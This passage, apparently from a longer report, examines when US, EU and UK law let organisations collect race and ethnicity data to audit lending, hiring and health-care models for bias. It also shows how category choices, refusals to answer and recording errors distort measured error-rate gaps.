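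- If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take corrective action in good time.

Corrective action can mean changing a policy, retraining staff, or offering a loan and compensation to someone the lender wrongly refused. The Federal Reserve's explanation allows people who handle loans to use self-test data for this purpose. The data are therefore close to evaluation-only, except that an applicant's answer can affect that applicant's own case, but only as part of correcting a likely violation.

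A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public, or if it cites the results in its own defence. It also loses the privilege if it fails to produce the records needed to decide whether the privilege applies, and it must generally keep those records for 25 months. It can show the results to an outside compliance consultant without losing the privilege. Losing the privilege through disclosure does not make the original collection illegal.

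Even when the privilege is intact, it does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under state law. Once a court has found a violation of ECOA, or the lender has admitted one, the other side can obtain the results to help determine the penalty or remedy.

These terms give lenders a reason to keep their findings private. Mortgage lenders must publish their approval rates by race, but a credit card company that published such rates from a self-test would lose its legal protection.

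The rule is also somewhat hard to apply to the audit of a predictive model. Suppose a card company asks 20,000 applicants about their race and links the answers to its model's scores and to later repayments. The answers are new information, but the scores and repayments are ordinary business records, which regulators can still obtain. Under the official commentary, the privilege does not cover statistical analysis of data from existing loan files. But the privilege does cover analysis of information that the self-test created, and the Federal Reserve expected lenders to combine applicants' answers with other data. An audit of this kind therefore probably qualifies.

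An audit that estimated race from the names and addresses already in the files probably would not get the legal protection, because the estimates derive from those files. It would, however, let the company avoid asking anyone a sensitive question.

### Small businesses: Congress requires the question

Many of the 1999 comments were about small businesses, and in 2010 Congress took up the issue the Board had left to it. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, requires lenders to collect and report data on small businesses' credit applications, including the owners' race, ethnicity and sex. According to the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*, the aims are to help enforce fair lending laws and to identify where women-owned, minority-owned and small businesses need credit.

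The CFPB took until March 2023 to issue a final rule. Lenders challenged it in three jurisdictions, and the agency postponed its deadlines more than once. On 1 May 2026 it published a much narrower version. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business loans a lender must make each year to be covered | 100 | 1,000, two years in a row |
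| Approximate number of lenders covered | 2,500 | 280 |
| Highest annual revenue of a "small" business | $5 million | $1 million |
| Interest rates, fees and reasons for refusal | Reported | Not reported |
| Race and ethnicity | Detailed subcategories | Broad categories only |
| Low response rates | Treated as a sign that the lender discouraged answers | Not automatically treated as such a sign |

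The new rule also exempts merchant cash advances, loans of $1,000 or less, and all agricultural loans, even though concern about small farms helped start the debate in 1995.

The number of lenders covered falls by almost 90%, but the share of loans covered should fall by less, because the threshold keeps the lenders that make the most loans. The loss of detail may matter more, because an auditor could use the remaining data to find that lenders refuse Black business owners more often, but not that they charge those owners higher interest. Without the reasons for refusal, it will also be harder to tell which part of a lender's process produces a gap.

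Lenders must start collecting the data on 1 January 2028 and report it in 2029, almost two decades after Congress passed the requirement. The law also restricts which of a lender's staff may see the answers.

### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

Nine days before the small-business rule, the CFPB published a disparate-impact rule that could affect auditing more. Disparate impact is discrimination through the effects of a practice that looks neutral, whereas disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

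Suppose a lender's model penalises people who have recently moved house, and this excludes a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. Under the old version of Regulation B, the penalty could be illegal even if the lender did not mean to discriminate, unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Under the new version, as quoted by the NCLC, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected attribute. An applicant would now have to show that the lender penalised recent movers in order to exclude Black applicants.

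The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) defends the change mainly by citing the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some discrimination laws, including those on employment and housing, but it has never decided whether ECOA permits them. The CFPB points out that ECOA lacks the language about effects found in those laws, and that the Federal Reserve relied only on congressional committee reports when it read disparate impact into the Act. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, and according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026), the agency concludes that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. The change also follows President Trump's executive order of April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

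The case against the rule starts from the same committee reports. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts applying ECOA should be guided by *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The NCLC adds that regulators and courts read the Act this way for about 50 years, during which Congress amended it several times without objecting. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. The committee reports are good evidence of what Congress intended, but they will count for less with judges who think a statute's wording should decide the matter.

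A court is now considering the dispute. Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to clients including financial institutions, and SolasAI as a software developer. Companies that help lenders test for discrimination presumably lose business when lenders have less reason to test.

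The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The last written argument is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

### Why a lender might still audit

Disparate impact liability gave lenders a defensive reason to audit their models. Because a neutral-looking model could break the law through its effects, a careful lender would want to find any large gap between groups before a regulator did, and to know whether another model could serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. The 2026 rule removes much of that reason for credit unrelated to housing, such as credit cards and car loans.

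It could also make an audit less risky. Legal staff at the companies that Andrus and colleagues studied feared that measuring a disparity would create evidence against the company, and such evidence does less damage if the disparity breaks no federal rule. But a lender that faces little legal risk from a disparity also has little legal reason to pay someone to look for it, and that effect is probably stronger.

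Lenders still have several legal reasons to audit. ECOA forbids intentional discrimination, including through proxies, and a standard way to look for it is to compare how a lender treats similar applicants of different races. If an audit shows that an input serves mainly as a proxy for race and the lender keeps using it, a plaintiff might cite the audit as evidence of intent, although a lender can know about an effect without intending it.

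The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages and other credit tied to housing. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the NCLC points out that the claims do not depend on it. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a legal reason to analyse the race and ethnicity data they hold.

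State law can impose similar duties for other loans. The NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

New York law may hold a card company that lends there responsible for unequal effects, but federal law still forbids the company to ask applicants about race except in a self-test, which must be designed to check compliance with ECOA. The CFPB's commentary excludes tests designed to check compliance with other laws. If ECOA does not cover unequal effects, a regulator could argue that a study of them is not a self-test, in which case the company would have no right to ask about race.

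The company could reply that a large unexplained gap is a reason to suspect intentional discrimination, so measuring gaps is part of checking compliance with ECOA. This seems the better argument, since a lender can hardly investigate disparate treatment without comparing groups. But the company's lawyers might not want to be the first to rely on it, especially because the privilege would not protect the results from a lawsuit brought only under New York law.

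### Hiring and health care

The rule for employers is almost the reverse of the credit card rule. Federal law does not forbid employers to ask job applicants about race, although showing the answers to the person making the hiring decision can lead to a discrimination claim. In 1978, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in which they told employers to keep records showing how their hiring methods affected people of each race and sex. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a group's selection rate may indicate a problem if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 30 of 100 white applicants and 10 of 50 Black applicants, the rates are 30% and 20%. The second rate is only two-thirds of the first, so the employer should look more closely at its hiring methods.

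Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in hiring than in lending. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs*, and in 1991 Congress wrote the burdens of proof for these cases into the statute, so an agency cannot abolish disparate impact claims by rewriting a regulation. Agencies can still collect less data and bring fewer cases. The 2025 executive order covers every field, and the proposal to end federal employer reports would remove a national source of data on workers' race.

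Health care has no general federal ban on asking about race like the one in Regulation B, and hospitals routinely ask patients. The main federal rule on hospitals' models comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 regulation under that section required hospitals and other providers, from 1 May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each such tool, they also had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

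That duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the regulation did not expressly require providers to compare error rates across groups. The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex but not race, so a hospital looking for tools that use race as an input would have missed it. The regulation also banned discrimination through such tools more broadly, but a hospital could know that this score treated Black patients unequally only if it chose to compare results by race.

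## European law: using sensitive data to find and correct bias

In the United States, whether an organisation may ask about race depends largely on its industry. The European Union starts from a single rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bans organisations from processing data on a person's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing, so the ban covers the auditor's records as well as the question on the form. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has provided an exception for finding and correcting bias in AI systems. The exception has six conditions, some of which are hard to reconcile with the way audits work.

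### Why consent rarely solves the problem

Racial or ethnic origin is special category data. *Article 4a*, a reference page on the AI Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the other categories: political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

This list only partly matches EU discrimination law, which protects people on six grounds: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), a working paper on the AI Act, points out that age and gender are not special category data. Under the ordinary data protection rules, an employer can therefore check whether its hiring model rejects more women than men. To check by ethnicity, or to compare Black women with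 white women, it needs an exception.

The obvious exception is explicit consent, but consent counts only if the person gives it freely. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) brought together computer scientists, lawyers and a large European job platform to design a way of monitoring hiring systems for bias. They cite the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR, which considers consent unlikely to be free where one side has power over the other. A job applicant may suspect that refusing will count against them, even if told otherwise. The team concluded that a hiring company generally cannot rely on applicants' consent. In their design, applicants instead give consent to an independent third party, only after learning the outcome of their application.

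The other exceptions that might fit an audit depend on a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no member state with a law that allowed organisations to use sensitive data to remove bias from AI. An organisation that could not get valid consent had no lawful way to run the audit.

### Who may use the exception

The AI Act, passed in 2024, first addressed the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias through an exception in Article 10(5). The exception covered only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. It was open to providers (organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and release it under their own name) but not to deployers (organisations that use a system). It never took effect, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a six days before its start date of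 2 August 2026.

Article 4a(1) keeps the old permission for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Under Article 4a(2), using the data must also be strictly necessary to find and correct possible biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. The same words define the biases that high-risk providers have to look for, so this extra requirement adds less than it seems to. It would probably still prevent a music app from collecting data on ethnicity to improve its recommendations.

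The Dutch dating app Breeze shows why legislators might want the wider permission. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk under the AI Act, so, as van Bekkum observes, the old exception would not have let Breeze use the data it needed. Article 4a(2) would probably allow it. The regulation itself gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences.

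The wider permission does not oblige anyone to test for bias, and Article 4a(2) ends with a sentence to that effect. The Act's bias duties fall on providers of high-risk systems and come from other articles:

- Under Article 10(2), points (f) and (g), they must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could cause the harms listed above, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.
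- Under Article 15(4), which *It's complicated* (2025) distinguishes from the duty to examine data, providers of systems that keep learning after release must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
- Under Article 72, they must monitor how a system performs throughout its lifetime. He and colleagues count checks for discriminatory outputs as part of this.

The duties in Articles 10 and 15 start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring and bank loan decisions. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system released before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Organisations may already use ethnicity data to look for bias, but Article 10 does not require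 them to until these duties start. The permission came first so that providers could prepare.

### The six conditions

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions and comply with the rest of the GDPR. The use of the data must be "strictly necessary" throughout, which the EU's Court of Justice interprets narrowly. Van Bekkum takes this to mean that an organisation must define precisely which biases it is looking for and choose the least intrusive method that works, for example by testing a sample instead of everyone. The sample must still include enough cases from each group for a reliable comparison.

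**No adequate substitute.** An organisation may use special category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Van Bekkum gives an example based on a real audit of the Dutch student grants agency. The agency uses a model with data on students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address to find those who falsely claim to live away from home. It could use published figures on ethnicity by postcode to check whether the model flags some ethnic groups more often, but those figures describe everyone in an area, and students with grants are probably not typical of their neighbours.

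To produce realistic synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, a developer needs some real data on ethnicity. According to *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, from the European Disability Forum, the artificial records may also reproduce the gaps and biases of the originals. Anonymised data would be enough if someone had made all the links an audit needs before removing the identities, but few organisations can count on that.

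**Limits on re-use.** The organisation must use technical means to restrict re-use of the data, so a written policy alone would not be enough. An employer could, for instance, keep the answers in a database that its hiring software cannot query. The organisation must also apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. Article 4a mentions pseudonymisation, which usually means replacing names with codes, and an organisation could go further with secure computation.

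**Access control.** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the organisation must control and document their access. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist for recruiters, which includes checking whether the system's logs record each time someone opens the data. The access condition does not expressly exclude the manager who decides whom to hire, but the permission would not cover a manager who considered an applicant's ethnicity in that decision, because doing so would not detect or correct bias in the system.

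**No access by other parties.** The organisation may not send the data to anyone else or let anyone else see them.

**Deletion.** The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or once the retention period ends, whichever comes first. One item on the recruitment checklist is therefore whether the organisation has defined a clear retention period.

**Recorded reasons.** The organisation must record why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked. The checklist suggests a statistical analysis to show this. That is slightly circular, since an organisation may need some real ethnicity data to show that the substitutes fail.

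### Deleting the data and checking again

Models and applicants change, so bias can appear after an audit has found none. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) quotes the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, which would have let providers use sensitive data to monitor bias as well as to detect and correct it. Legislators dropped monitoring from the final version. Van Bekkum concludes that they did not want providers to process such data continuously while a system was in use, and He and colleagues found no basis in the Act for using the data after release. Both analyses concern Article 10(5), but Article 4a does not mention monitoring either.

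Van Bekkum reads the old exception even more narrowly, as covering biases in the training, validation and testing data but not biases in the model itself, because it referred to the duty in Article 10(2). Taken literally, this reading would exclude much of what auditors measure, such as whether a model misses more sick patients in one group. The recruitment checklist conflicts with this reading, since it gives checking whether a model's accuracy differs by gender or ethnicity as an example of a purpose. The checklist's approach seems more workable, because a provider can hardly tell whether a bias in its data is likely to lead to discrimination without looking at how a model trained on those data behaves.

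Article 4a keeps the reference to Article 10(2) for providers of high-risk systems but drops it for everyone else. This seems to mean that an employer may use sensitive data to look for bias in the live results of a hiring system, while the company that built the system may use such data only during development. That would be odd, because the builder is the one with a duty to monitor.

The employer must still delete the data after correcting a bias. Suppose an employer finds in 2028 that its screening model rejects too many qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The supplier retrains the model, and the employer confirms that the bias has been corrected, then deletes the applicants' answers about their ethnicity. When the supplier updates the model in 2029, the employer cannot repeat the test on the same applicants. It has to collect new answers and justify collecting them again.

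This is hardest on small groups. If 25 qualified people from a group apply each year, the employer needs four years of data to reach 100, and it may have to delete the early answers before then. It could keep anonymous totals, such as the number of qualified applicants whom the model rejected, and add them up over the years. But it could not use those totals to test a new model, because the new model would have to score each person again. Very small totals might also identify someone.

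If the audit finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so the end of the retention period is the only deadline for deleting the data. An organisation could make that period long enough for several rounds of testing if it can show that keeping the data is strictly necessary. A regulator might well conclude that this amounts to ongoing monitoring.

### Outside auditors

An employer that wants a credible audit will often hire an independent auditor, but the ban on access by other parties makes this difficult. Article 4a does not define "other parties". Under the GDPR, a processor, meaning a firm that handles data on another organisation's behalf and under its instructions, is not a third party. If "other parties" means the same as "third parties", an employer can hire an auditor as its processor. But a court could read the different wording as a stricter ban. An independent auditor might also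 want to decide alone which data to use and what to test, and may then not qualify as a processor.

The cautious solution is for the auditor to write the analysis code and the employer's staff to run it and return only group totals. The auditor then has to trust the employer to use the right data.

The ban also keeps providers and deployers from combining their information. In van Bekkum's example, a Greek company develops a hiring system and a Dutch employer rents it. Only the Greek company can change the model, but it does not know the Dutch applicants' ethnicity or how the employer uses the scores. The employer could find out the applicants' ethnicity. Article 4a improves on the old text by giving the employer its own permission to process this data, but the employer still may not share it with the developer. The employer can report error rates for each group, which would alert the developer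 to a problem but might not be enough to fix it.

Van Bekkum thinks a provider could also receive data, perhaps anonymised, from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. This would spare applicants another sensitive question, but only if the office has data on those applicants and can link the data to the model's results.

### Whether permission is a legal basis

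Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a lawful basis under Article 6 to use data on ethnicity, as it does for any personal data. It also needs an exception under Article 9 to the ban on processing special category data.

Article 4a seems to supply the exception. The GDPR allows one for reasons of substantial public interest if an EU or national law provides for it, with proportionate limits and specific safeguards. The preamble to the 2026 regulation describes finding and correcting bias as such an interest and cites the relevant part of Article 9, but does not mention Article 6.

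Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 10 requires them to examine their data for bias. This basis is arguably available only once that duty applies, so a provider preparing in 2026 may need another. It is not available to organisations that rely on Article 4a(2), which expressly creates no duty. A public authority could instead rely on its public tasks, but van Bekkum finds it unclear whether a private company could do the same.

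Most private companies would probably have to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, which means weighing their reasons for using the data against people's rights. Preventing discrimination is a strong reason, so a company with no legal duty to audit its model may still be able to do so. But it must tell people about the use and give them a chance to object, and van Bekkum warns that many objections could make the data unrepresentative. The GDPR's general right to object does not apply when an organisation processes data to meet a legal obligation, so whether people can object depends partly on the legal basis.

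### What the data protection authorities asked for

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reviewed the Commission's draft of Article 4a in January 2026. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the wider permission in principle. They accepted that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in an audit, but reasoned that uncorrected bias could harm many more people once a system is in use. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could include every system capable of serious harm. Their requests concerned the limits:

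| Issue | Commission's draft | What the authorities wanted | Final Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| How necessary the data must be | "Necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" under Article 4a(2) | Strictly necessary for everyone | Strictly necessary for everyone |
| Systems that are not high-risk | All covered | Only where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious" | Only biases likely to cause the listed harms |
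| Examples of such systems | None | Specific examples in the preamble | One, on permits and licences |
| Whether "may" implies a duty to test | Unclear | A clear statement if a duty was intended | No duty |

The authorities got most of what they wanted. The main omission is an explicit threshold of seriousness, so an organisation has to show that harm is likely but not how serious it would be. The authorities were concerned about the word "may" because the GDPR requires a clear legal basis. The final text settles whether there is a duty, but this removes the easiest answer to the question about Article 6.

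The opinion also stressed that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of data use under Article 4a. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which will cover bias detection. The guidelines could settle some of the disputes over monitoring and outside access.

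### The objections

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, urged the European Parliament to reject the whole 2026 regulation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with organisations including Amnesty International, argues that Article 4a will make the use of sensitive data a normal part of AI development when it should be exceptional. EDRi also considers pseudonymisation weak protection, because AI tools can identify the people behind the pseudonyms. It sees too little oversight of systems that are not high-risk, because they are exempt from most of the Act's other requirements.

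How well pseudonymisation protects people depends on what else is in the file. A table with only ethnicity, score and outcome gives an intruder little information to identify anyone, whereas a full set of CVs reveals a great deal even with the names removed. Measuring a gap often requires only the short table, but finding its cause may require the CVs. Data protection authorities can supervise every user of Article 4a, whatever the system's risk level. But Article 4a does not require organisations to notify anyone before they start, so an authority may not know which organisations to check.

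The European Disability Forum (EDF) shares many of these concerns, though it wants organisations to find and correct bias. It mainly objects that far more organisations are allowed to use sensitive data than are required to test for bias. These organisations largely judge for themselves whether they need the data and have kept within the limits. EDF also objects that they can use the data without consent, so the public interest in correcting bias can override a person's wish to refuse. It reports similar warnings from European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions. It also reports a call from children's organisations to exclude children's data, which legislators did not adopt.

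The objection about consent is strongest where an organisation already has the information. A benefits office may know who is disabled, and under Article 4a it could use those records in an audit without asking them. Most employers and lenders do not know people's ethnicity and would have to ask. Article 4a permits them to process the answers but does not require anyone to answer.

### The British alternative

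The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a simpler rule for monitoring equality. Under Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation may process data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation without consent if it needs them to identify, or keep under review, whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. It may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, or in a way that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone can give the organisation written notice to stop using their data for this purpose.

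The British condition comes close to a legal definition of evaluation-only data. Keeping equality under review clearly includes repeated monitoring. The condition has no equivalent of the EU's rules on deleting data after a correction or keeping it from other parties, although the general data protection rules still apply. It also gives individuals a firmer right to refuse than Article 4a does. It is weaker on correcting bias, which Article 4a expressly covers. The British condition covers reviewing equality with a view to promoting it, and it is less clear whether that would let a developer use the data to retrain a model.

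## How categories, refusals and recording errors distort the results

Even where the law lets an organisation ask about race, its records may not accurately describe the people in the audit. The form may lack a category that fits someone, some people will decline to answer, and staff may enter a race that the person never reported. These problems can make a real gap between groups in the model's error rates look much smaller or larger than it is.

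### The categories on the form

Datasets for building and testing models tend to copy their racial categories from the US census, as Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out. The census in turn follows a federal standard. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the 1997 version. Under the new standard, agencies ask one question about race and ethnicity, and people choose as many of these seven categories as apply:

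- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Asian
- Black or African American
- Hispanic or Latino
- Middle Eastern or North African
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- White

Under the old standard, Hispanic ethnicity was a separate question, and agencies counted Middle Eastern and North African people as White. The new standard also requires agencies to collect more detailed categories, such as Chinese or Lebanese, by default.

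The standard is in force, but most forms do not have to follow it yet. The Office of Management and Budget said in September 2025 that the revisions "continue to be in effect" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025), although the Trump administration is reviewing them. The current deadline for agencies' forms is 28 September 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. Some have already changed their surveys, but the Census Bureau has dropped its plan to change its largest one in 2027.

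In September, the Census Bureau (2026) published a proposal to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, which was still not final in mid-November. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expected the administration to adopt the proposal largely unchanged, perhaps restoring race and ethnicity as a concession to critics.

Auditors will therefore encounter both sets of categories for years, and which set a hospital uses affects the results. Suppose a hospital using the old form has 1,000 sick patients recorded as White, including 50 with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds. The model flags 855 of the other 950 (90%) but only 30 of these 50 (60%). The hospital sees only the combined sensitivity for White patients, 88.5%. If it switches to the new form and all 50 choose the new category, that figure rises to 90% although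 the model hasn't changed. To compare results before and after the switch, an auditor has to convert one set of categories into the other. The Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) describes plans for statistical tools that would do this.

Broad categories can mislead by hiding differences between subgroups. KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024) notes that Asian people as a whole do as well as or better than White people on most health measures, which masks worse results in some Asian subgroups. Finer categories reveal more but leave fewer people in each, which makes the estimates less precise.

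It makes sense to collect detailed categories, as Oregon's health authority does for 42 groups, because nobody can split a broad category afterwards. Auditors can then merge categories in the analysis where numbers are small, but they should decide how before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick the grouping that hides a gap.

Rules for excluding small groups can also remove too much data. New York City requires a published bias audit of automated hiring tools but lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data (Tomar, 2025, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*). With 200,000 applicants, auditors could exclude a group of nearly 4,000 people, which is plenty for an audit. A minimum count would work better than a percentage. Tomar's experiments use a minimum of 25 people, though estimates for groups that small are very rough.

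### People with more than one identity

In KFF's analysis of 2023 survey data, 81% of American Indian and Alaska Native people and 66% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people identified with more than one racial or ethnic group. So did about a fifth of Asian, Black and White people. An auditor who moves everyone who chose more than one group into a "multiracial" category could therefore remove about four in five American Indian and Alaska Native patients from that group.

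Auditors can instead count people in every group they choose. Suppose 100 sick patients choose only Black and the model flags 60 of them, while another 20 choose both Black and White and the model flags 18. Sensitivity for Black patients is 60% if auditors count only the first set and 65% if they count both. Either rule is defensible, but auditors have to state which one they used and use it every year.

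The 1977 federal standard assigned each person of mixed background to the one category that best matched how their community saw them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The 2024 question lets someone choose both Black and Hispanic, but Michigan Public reports that some researchers still fear it will obscure Afro-Latino people in the statistics. To find out whether a model fails them, an auditor has to separately examine the results for people who chose both categories.

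### Self-report and observation

Until the mid-20th century, US census takers decided each person's race by looking at them and applying official rules. People now answer for themselves, and the 1997 standard made self-identification the preferred method except where observation was more practical. Mortgage lenders still use observation when someone who applies in person declines to answer. Regulation B requires them to note the applicant's race and ethnicity based on appearance or surname.

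Self-report and an observer's label can give different answers for the same person. Mickel cites research on the 2010 census in which Puerto Ricans and Dominicans often described their race differently from how others in the United States would classify them by appearance. Self-report is probably better for most audits, because a clerk's guess is least reliable for people of mixed or unfamiliar background. But if the worry is that doctors overlook a disease in patients who look Black to them, the doctor's impression causes the harm, and an observer's label may match that impression more closely. A hospital that mixes the two kinds of label without recording which is which cannot properly study differences by either self-reported or perceived race.

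Identities also change. Mickel notes that young Latinos' racial identification shifts between adolescence and adulthood. At children's hospitals, a parent usually answers first, and the child may later disagree. *A patient and family data domain collection framework for identifying disparities* (Tan-McGrory, Bennett-AbuAyyash and colleagues, 2018), which draws on ten children's health systems in the United States and Canada, recommends asking the patient. Two Toronto hospitals ask patients themselves from age 13.

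Each entry should include a date and a note of who gave the answer. If a hospital overwrites old answers, an auditor who repeats last year's calculation may get a different result for the same patients and model.

### How refusals bias the result

In the earlier worked example, group B had 100 sick patients, of whom the model flagged 60 and missed 40. If 50 of the flagged patients state their race but only 20 of the missed ones do, the auditor knows of 70 sick patients in group B, 50 of them flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 71% instead of the true 60%. The usual 95% interval, 61% to 82%, excludes the true figure.

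Patients whose illness went unnoticed might well answer questions about race less often. If staff ask during treatment, these patients have had fewer chances to answer, and people may trust a hospital less after it has let them down.

Let *s* be the true sensitivity, *a* the share of flagged patients who answer and *b* the share of missed patients who answer. Then:

measured sensitivity = *sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

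If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out and the measured figure is correct. For example, if 70% of both the flagged and the missed patients in group B answer, the auditor sees 42 flagged and 28 missed, which is 60%. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Group B can therefore refuse more often than group A without biasing this measure, as long as refusing isn't linked to the model's result within either group.

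Statisticians call answers missing completely at random when refusals are unrelated to anything about the person. If refusals depend only on recorded information, an auditor can correct for them by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who respond less often. Answers are missing not at random when refusals still depend on something unrecorded, such as the missing answer itself, after allowing for everything in the data.

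The hospital knows which sick patients the model flagged, including those who refused to answer. Suppose both groups answered at the same rates, with five-sixths of flagged patients and half of missed patients responding. The auditor could then count each flagged patient who answered as 1.2 people and each missed patient who answered as two, which would restore group B's true counts of 60 flagged and 40 missed. But if everyone in group A answered, the response rates across the hospital would be 99% for flagged patients and 85% for missed patients. Weights based on those rates would lower group B's figure only from 71% to 68%. The auditor cannot tell from these records alone which situation applies.

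### Best-case and worst-case bounds

An auditor can avoid guessing by working out the most extreme results that the missing answers allow. Let *F* and *M* be the flagged and missed patients known to belong to a group, and let *f* and *m* be the flagged and missed patients of unknown race. Then:

- **Lowest possible sensitivity** = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M* + *m*), where every missed patient of unknown race belongs to the group and no flagged one does.
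- **Highest possible sensitivity** = (*F* + *f*) ÷ (*F* + *M* + *f*), where the reverse is true.

Suppose everyone in group A answered, leaving 10 flagged and 20 missed patients of unknown race. Group B's sensitivity must be between 56% (50 ÷ 90) and 75% (60 ÷ 80). Assigning the remaining unknown patients to group A in each case gives a gap between the groups of 13 to 35 percentage points. The auditor can therefore report that the model missed a larger share of group B's sick patients, whatever the missing answers were. These bounds do not allow for chance, and adding the usual margin of error at each end widens group B's range to about 45% to 84%.

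The bounds can quickly become too wide to use. If a tenth of group A's flagged and missed patients also refuse, group B's sensitivity could be anywhere from 51% to 88%, and the two groups might not differ. The 88% figure would be correct only if all 91 flagged patients of unknown race belonged to the small group B, which is unlikely, but the auditor needs other information to rule it out.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, use public statistics to narrow the range of possible fairness figures. They generate combinations of the data that fit both an organisation's records and, say, census figures on occupation and ethnicity, then report the highest and lowest fairness figures that result. The range contained the true value in all 25,000 simulated cases. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the protected attribute was missing for everyone,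 so they did not test the method on data where some people answered and others refused.

### What to report when answers are missing

Auditors can measure how well a model works for people who refuse to give their race. In the example where only group B refuses, the model flagged 10 of the 30 sick patients of unknown race, a sensitivity of 33%, compared with 87% overall. This difference strongly suggests that refusals are not random, and auditors should publish it. New York's hiring audits must at least include the number of people whose category is unknown.

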